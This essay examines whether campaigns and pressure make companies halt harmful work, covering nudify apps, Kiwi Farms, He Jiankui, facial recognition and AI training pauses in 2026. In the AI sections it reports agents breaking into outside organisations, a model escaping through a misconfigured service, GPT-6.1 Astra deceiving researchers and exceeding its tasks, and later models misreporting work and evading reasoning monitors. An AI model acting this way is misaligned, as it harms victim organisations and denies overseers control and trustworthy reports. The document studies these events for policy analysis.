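New apps, or ones that earlier searches had missed, were available after each round of removals. These investigators looked for different things, so their counts don't show whether the problem grew. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), Meta says it banned the November network's operator from its platforms in 2025. A year later, Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages linked to the same network.

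At one point the network was registering about 30 new app websites a week. If each lasted ten weeks, about 300 would be online at any time, and removing 19 of them would set the operator back by less than a week. If intermediaries removed every site within two weeks of its launch, only about 60 would be online. A campaign should therefore record how long each service stays online and press for faster removal instead of treating a one-off removal as a success.

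Apple responded in November by strengthening its written rules. Tsai points out that the old rules already banned nudify apps and hidden features, and doubts that Apple's review process can catch an app that changes after approval.

AI models can also return after a ban. Civitai announced its ban in advance, which gave users time to download the affected models. They then put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many creators moved to another site, Tensor.Art, but it soon restricted similar content, also because of pressure from payment processors. Payment processors can put pressure on each site a business moves to, but they have no leverage over someone who gives models away.

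### The attempt to force Kiwi Farms offline

The best measurements of what intermediaries can achieve come from outside AI. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies the attempt to shut down Kiwi Farms, an online harassment forum. In August 2022, armed police went to a Canadian trans activist's home after a forum member falsely told them she had committed murders. On 22 August she launched a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum as a customer. Cloudflare was protecting the forum from attacks that overload websites.

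Cloudflare first argued that it should not police content without a court order. Twelve days into the campaign, it dropped the forum. It cited an immediate threat to life and denied that public pressure had directly caused the decision. A Russian competitor took over but dropped the forum two days later. Other companies did the same, including several of the roughly 15 networks at the core of the internet.

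The researchers had all 10.1 million public posts on the forum, written by 59,200 users from 2013 to the end of 2022. They compared activity before and after Cloudflare withdrew on 3 September. They also examined web traffic estimates, 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, and 11,076 of the campaign's tweets.

Kiwi Farms went completely offline twice, for about a week in September and another in October. By the end of the year, its posts, active users and traffic had fallen to about half their earlier level. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, compared with half of the core users. The core users were the most active 9%, who had written about 80% of the posts.

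The campaigners gave up before the forum's owner did. Their tweets peaked at nearly 900 on 25 August and fell below 100 a day within a few weeks. The forum later returned to its earlier level of activity for a time, before moving mainly to the dark web in mid-2023.

Publicity also helped the forum at first. Web searches for the forum rose sevenfold after Cloudflare withdrew, and visits doubled the next day. Almost 1,500 people joined after the disruption, and for the first couple of weeks they were more abusive than existing members.

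The study had no comparison group of similar forums that companies left alone, but activity on Kiwi Farms' main rival barely changed, so a general decline in forum activity is an unlikely explanation. The researchers could not measure whether members harassed fewer people offline, the outcome that mattered most to the campaign.

They think the owner's technical skill made the forum resilient. He moved it between suppliers, built his own protection against attacks and eventually hosted it through his own company. He had also condemned the crimes some members committed, which made him harder to prosecute. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had cut him off in 2016, but the forum's overall activity didn't fall, presumably because he was willing to run it without making money.

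An AI system would be harder to stop than a forum in one respect, because someone can run a model privately, while a forum is useless if its members can't find it. But the largest AI models need many expensive chips, which few companies rent out, so they would be easier to stop than a forum that can run on ordinary web servers.

### How scientists responded to He Jiankui

The case of the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui is a useful analogy for staff who break their employer's rules. In November 2018, news broke that he had edited the genes of human embryos, trying to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Chinese investigators later said he had forged ethics approval and avoided supervision. His university in Shenzhen said it had not known about the work.

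He wanted other scientists' approval. He had prepared videos to announce the births and was due to speak at an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong that week. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the work, and the summit's organisers called it irresponsible. The Chinese government ordered him to stop within days. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison that December.

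Scientists could take away the recognition He Jiankui wanted, and their condemnation probably made it easier for the government to act. But they acted too late to prevent the births, and another woman was already pregnant with a third edited child. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans. Some had told him privately they disapproved, but none had stopped him or made the plans public. An AI researcher who hears that a colleague is secretly running a dangerous model may be just as reluctant to speak out, but would do more good by reporting it at once.

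The reaction may also have discouraged others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to produce more gene-edited babies. Scientists objected, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and Rebrikov has not announced any births. In 2022 He Jiankui left prison and set up a new laboratory in Beijing, though he said it would work on treatments for genetic diseases.

### When pressure is not enough

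Pressure is most likely to work on people whom campaigners can identify, who depend on others and who want those others' respect. He Jiankui met all three conditions. The disguised nudify network needed app stores and payment services as much as Civitai did, but it had no reputation to protect, so it could keep returning under new names.

People who share AI-made sexual images on the anonymous forum 4chan are harder still to influence. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identifies 61 particularly active providers there, who mainly use two freely available families of models. They do it for money and for recognition from other users, and they teach newcomers to do the same. They care about their standing only among people who admire what they do, and condemnation from outsiders might even improve it.

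The owner of a closed model can ban an abusive user, as Anthropic did when it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. But nobody can ban a person who runs a downloaded model at home, as people can do with small image generators on a good gaming computer. Most people who wanted to run a stolen frontier model would have to rent chips, so a cloud host could still stop them if it could recognise the model. Cloud hosts will be less able to do this if developers learn to fit the same abilities into smaller models.

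Once an anonymous and committed person has a copy of the weights and somewhere to run them, campaigners have little left to threaten. Police may still be able to find the person and seize the computers. Vu and colleagues conclude that even a series of court orders against service providers is unlikely to work well unless the authorities can arrest, restrain or deter the people who keep a site running. Likely victims can also strengthen their defences, for example by fixing software flaws that a stolen model might exploit.

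Campaigners can do more before a model's weights get out. They can press a frontier developer to protect its weights from thieves and limit which employees can copy them. They can also ask companies that publish weights to test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

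## Whether campaigns have caused AI companies to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, while protesters marched between their offices and staff signed statements. The campaigns did not necessarily cause the halts. The Hugging Face break-in could have led to both the halts and the surge in protest, since it alarmed the companies and brought PauseAI new volunteers.

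Four questions help to separate the two:

1. What did campaigners demand, and did the halt follow the demand and match it?
2. What else happened shortly before the halt?
3. What reason did the company give, and did it have a motive to give a different one?
4. Would the company probably have stopped anyway?

The last question matters most, because campaigners can claim more credit for a pause when nothing else had gone wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company whose AI agents have just broken into another firm would pause 80% of the time without a protest and 85% with one. Of every 85 pauses that followed protests, the protests would have caused only five. If a company with no recent accident would pause 2% of the time without a protest and 10% with one, protests would have caused eight of every ten pauses that followed them.

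Apple's reversal on photo scanning is a clear example of a company stopping because of outside pressure. In August 2021 it announced plans to scan photographs on customers' devices for images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud. Privacy groups objected, and a month later Apple postponed the plan, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers. It eventually cancelled the scanning. The critics had asked for exactly this, no accident could explain the decision, and Apple gave their objections as a reason. For each of the AI halts of 2026, the evidence that a campaign caused it is less clear.

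| Halt in 2026 | How long it lasted | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | Two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| **OpenAI:** its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same break-in, and signs that its Astra model was unusually good at hacking |
| **OpenAI:** training and most other work with its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
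| **OpenAI:** release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | The model had exceeded its instructions in tests |
| **Anthropic:** outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations |

### OpenAI's pause after the break-in

On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it shut down the service that ran its closed-off training environments, according to Help Net Security. The public did not learn of OpenAI's part in the attack until the next day, so public anger at the company can't explain this first shutdown.

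OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a longer pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run. Its reasons were the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company didn't mention any campaign.

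The pause did not match what anyone had demanded. Stop the AI Race wanted a promise to pause if rivals did, and "Pacing the Frontier" had asked the US government for help. The staff statement probably came too late to have caused the pause. If the two-week pause began on 20 July, as Help Net Security's account suggests, it was more than half over when staff published the statement on 28 July.

OpenAI would almost certainly have paused training even without campaigners. Its agents had compromised the systems it trained models on, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they had also hacked four other services. Any company in that position would want to know how the agents got out before running more of them. OpenAI also risked lawsuits from the victims if its agents did this again.

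Campaigners and staff may have had more influence on how OpenAI publicised the pause than on the pause itself. OpenAI chose to publish an account of it when, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) found, AI companies were facing increased scrutiny. It also described its decision as "pacing", three weeks after more than 1,100 AI employees had popularised that word in a statement OpenAI had helped to draft. Its use of the word is weak evidence of influence over training, but it suggests that OpenAI was writing partly for those employees.

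OpenAI also now requires monitoring software to cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the software identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The extra computing power is still needed after training resumes, so the rules may slow the company for longer than the two-week pause did.

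Some work stayed paused after the announcement. Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment research at OpenAI, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. But OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

### The September pause

A much smaller incident led to a broader halt. On 20 September a research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found that a misconfigured address-lookup service would pass messages to the outside world, and used it to question a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until someone cancelled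 it about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and nearly all other work in which those models used tools. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of their sealed environments, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI also says it will never resume training the model that reached the chatbot, but this permanent halt applies to only one research model, which outsiders had not known about.

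Campaigners have a slightly better claim to have influenced OpenAI's pause in September. OpenAI halted more of its work then, after one model asked a chatbot for help with a puzzle, than it had in July, after agents broke into several companies. Before the September pause, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the July break-in, and, three days beforehand, Stop the AI Race had marched to OpenAI. These events could have made OpenAI quicker to stop.

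But the company had also just adopted stricter rules in response to what happened in July. The September incident showed that its automatic stop didn't work, which was a good reason to halt everything else that relied on the same controls. The Associated Press tied the pause to a different discovery, that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. That would have given the company a strong reason to appear careful to the federal government. Of the outside pressures, government attention therefore seems at least as likely as street protest to have affected the decision.

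On 1 October, the day training resumed, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had been pressing it on safety. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the decision to resume training. But the dismissals make staff pressure a less convincing explanation for the pause, because a company that had paused to satisfy worried staff would have had good reason to avoid them.

The restrictions lasted longer than the pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has them practise on a stored collection of web pages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the same policy on 18 November. The company plans to keep the policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

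### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) states that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying it wanted the model to be better at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

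No major campaign had asked for this model in particular to be withheld. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold it, because businesses are unlikely to pay for an agent that opens applications without permission and then misreports its work. The company would probably have delayed the release even without the protests outside.

OpenAI unveiled a replacement about seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's share listing. On 18 November, OpenAI cited its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of how it was pacing development.

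The delay probably did not solve the original problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. The new model performed about as well on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the software that monitors its reasoning. The comparison does not include the cancelled version, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be an improvement on that version. But it seems slightly worse than the model customers already had at honest reporting, one of the two things OpenAI had wanted to improve.

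### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's halt followed much the same pattern. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

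Once again, Anthropic had just had an accident and stopped the kind of work most likely to cause another. Its staff may have made the decision easier, since many had signed "Pacing the Frontier". The company was also preparing to sell shares, and another break-in would have been hard to explain to investors.

The August pause was narrow. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after its post. In November, protesters outside its headquarters were still demanding that it stop work on recursive self-improvement, which the pause had not covered.

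### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed that AI companies first accept embedded evaluators and then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally as a third step. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", without committing xAI to anything.

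Coxon's resignation four days earlier may have affected when Amodei published the essay, but a commitment to let outsiders work inside the company probably took longer than that to prepare. Amodei had also signed the staff statement in July. Staff pressure is a plausible cause of the essay, though not of the 20 July shutdown, but Amodei may already have agreed with his staff.

Altman's quick reply resembles what happened when Citigroup changed its lending policy and then wanted other banks to do the same. Evaluators might discover embarrassing things, but they don't stop a company from training, so OpenAI gave up far less by matching the promise than it would have by matching a halt.

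The companies have delivered rather little of this so far. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review they had completed inside OpenAI. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released systems, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the fixes. The review took place "earlier in 2026", so some of it may have come before the September promise.

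Anthropic seems to have planned to keep its promise but not to have carried out the plan. In November, Astral Codex Ten was still urging AI staff to demand a firm date for the evaluators' arrival, which suggests that the companies had not set one.

The pilot found weaknesses, so embedded evaluators can be useful. But they can't order a halt. If they find something alarming, the company decides what to do about it, and OpenAI also decides what its evaluators may publish.

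### The facial recognition halts of 2020

Three large companies restricted their facial recognition businesses within four days in June 2020. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June Amazon announced that police could not use its Rekognition face-matching software for a year. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

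Researchers had supplied the first evidence against these products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's sex from photographs. It was wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In June 2018, Amazon employees asked their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop selling Rekognition to police. A year later, investors put two proposals to a shareholder vote. Only 2.4% of votes supported a ban on selling Rekognition to governments, and 27.5% supported a study of the risks.

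Amazon kept selling. On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and millions of Americans protested against racism and police violence.

The protests almost certainly determined when the companies acted, because the software was no less accurate in June than in May. They are less likely to have determined what the companies did, because most of the marchers weren't protesting against facial recognition. Researchers, staff and civil liberties groups had been making a specific demand for two years, and the companies could meet it at once when they wanted to respond to the protests.

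The companies could also meet the demand at little cost. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, one of the best-known users of Rekognition, paid Amazon about $7 a month for it. A frontier developer that halted training, by contrast, would give up its most important work.

| Company | What it promised | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | No police use of its face matching for a year | Amazon extended the ban in 2021 until further notice and said in January 2024 that it had not relaxed it |
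| **Microsoft** | No sales to US police departments until a national law | Still in force in May 2024, when Microsoft applied a similar ban to its newer AI services |
| **IBM** | No general-purpose facial recognition | About three years, on its critics' reading |

IBM's critics point to a contract worth about £55m that it took in 2023 to build a biometric system for the British government, including face matching for police. IBM said this was not general-purpose facial recognition and so did not break its promise. Amazon also had a dispute over wording in January 2024, after the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. Amazon replied that the software could do many things besides comparing faces.

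Even so, these promises lasted far longer than any training pause of 2026. A company can go years without selling face matching to police and lose little, but a developer falls further behind its competitors every week it doesn't train.

### A study of 43 disputes over AI

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined what happens when people challenge the organisations that build or use AI. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which produced 296 results, and also drew on news reports and two earlier academic collections. Removing duplicates left 87 possible cases. They kept those in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing new. The final 43 cases include disputes over a British exam-grading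 algorithm and Google's military contracts.

The researchers sorted the results into four levels, and one case could reach several of them:

- Individuals got compensation or had a decision reversed.
- An organisation repaired or abandoned the system.
- A policy, law or business practice changed.
- Little or nothing changed, or the dispute remained unresolved.

The researchers record that an organisation abandoned something in 16 of the 43 cases. Two of the cases, the open letter of March 2023 and Guido Reichstadter's 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic, involved demands for a halt to frontier AI development. The researchers found no concrete result from either.

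They also identified six ways in which organisations resist:

| Response | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| **Deny responsibility** | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions |
| **Deny or play down the harm** | The self-driving car company Cruise at first left out of a report that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| **Restrict who can complain, or where** | Google's Nimbus contract prevented it from withdrawing its services |
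| **Defend the system** | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| **Keep information secret** | Idaho claimed that its formula for disability care budgets was a trade secret |
| **Concede a little, or later** | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers while continuing the practice |

The quickest successes came where the harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and the organisation had another method it could use immediately. Within days of protests, Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had put frontline doctors behind other staff for Covid-19 vaccines, and the British government reversed the exam grades. By contrast, the 2023 letter warned of future harm and threatened the main business of the companies it addressed. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners in that position may do better to collect evidence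 and win procedural safeguards first.

That explanation fits what happened afterwards. The July break-in harmed a real company, and OpenAI's own investigation showed who was responsible. But training is still central to the business, and developers have no substitute they could adopt in a week. One would therefore expect short, partial halts after accidents, which is what the companies carried out.

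But 16 out of 43 isn't a success rate, because the researchers relied on public records and so missed failed complaints and concessions that were never made public. They also chose cases for variety, and one of their two academic sources was a collection of systems that organisations had already discontinued. They had no comparison group of similar organisations that had faced no challenge, so they can't say how many of the challenged organisations would have changed course anyway.

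The outcomes they list can also look more permanent than they are. They count Project Maven as an abandonment, although the programme continued with another contractor and Google later dropped its weapons pledge. They describe San Francisco's 2019 ban on government use of facial recognition as reform, but also report that voters weakened the city's oversight of police surveillance in 2024.

### Why halts lapse

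Some halts end because the company has fixed the problem that prompted them. OpenAI stopped training in September to repair its defences and, by its own account, resumed after repairing them. Campaigners may think the repairs were inadequate, but the company never promised to stop for longer.

Companies abandon other promises because keeping them becomes a competitive disadvantage. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and Transformer reported.

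The 2023 promise could have obliged Anthropic to halt while its rivals carried on. The company understandably changed its mind as competition increased, but a promise it could cancel whenever rivals caught up was never much protection. Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway, after its models had broken into other organisations.

The dispute over Google DeepMind is mostly about what the company promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies signed safety commitments. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. They also agreed to be open about how they assessed those risks.

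Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. PauseAI held a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's letter accusing the company of breaking its word. Google DeepMind said it was keeping its commitments.

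Google released its report after the public could already use the model. PauseAI could show that this was late by any sensible standard, and it seems contrary to the spirit of the Seoul promises. But the companies had not agreed to a publication deadline, as Google could point out, and they had promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks.

### What makes a promise checkable

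A promise is much easier to enforce if it includes a date, a named activity, an outside inspector and a penalty. The promises in this section mostly have one or two of these:

| Promise | Date | Named activity | Outside inspector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon's 2020 moratorium** | One year at first | Police use of its face matching | No | No |
| **Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause** | No, it depended on safety tests | Training and releasing more capable models | No | No |
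| **Seoul commitments** | No deadline for each model's report | Partly | Optional | No |
| **OpenAI's offline training** | No | Frontier training with live internet access | Partly, through METR and Redwood Research | None announced |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Apparently none by November 2026 | Access for evaluators | Yes, if they arrive | None announced |

When a pause has an end date, people know when to ask whether it will continue. Amazon had to announce a decision when its one-year ban was due to end in 2021, and it extended the ban. OpenAI can restore internet access to its training whenever it judges its safeguards good enough, so reporters have no set date on which to ask about it.

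The activity has to be specific enough that both sides would recognise a breach. Someone with access to the data centre could check a commitment to "no training run above a stated amount of computing power before 1 March", but not one to "responsible pacing", because a company can describe almost any delay that way, including one it wanted for commercial reasons.

Inspectors need to see the work while it is under way and be able to report on it without the company's approval. They also need to return to check for fixes, since METR and Redwood Research could find flaws at OpenAI and still not know whether the company had fixed them.

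The penalty has to be large enough to deter a company that thinks it might escape detection, as in the two-company example. No AI company is known to have accepted such a penalty. A company could deposit money that it would forfeit if the inspector found a breach, or sign a contract that its rivals could enforce in court, though the contract would have to comply with antitrust law.

Even a court order may take years to work. People with disabilities sued Idaho in 2012 over the secret formula that set their care budgets. The state agreed to replace the formula in a 2017 settlement but still hadn't finished eight years later. Pi and colleagues report that in March 2025 a judge held the responsible department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise the work. The claimants could enforce the state's written promise because a judge could punish the state for breaking it, but campaigners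 who win a promise from an AI company usually have to rely on bad publicity to enforce it.
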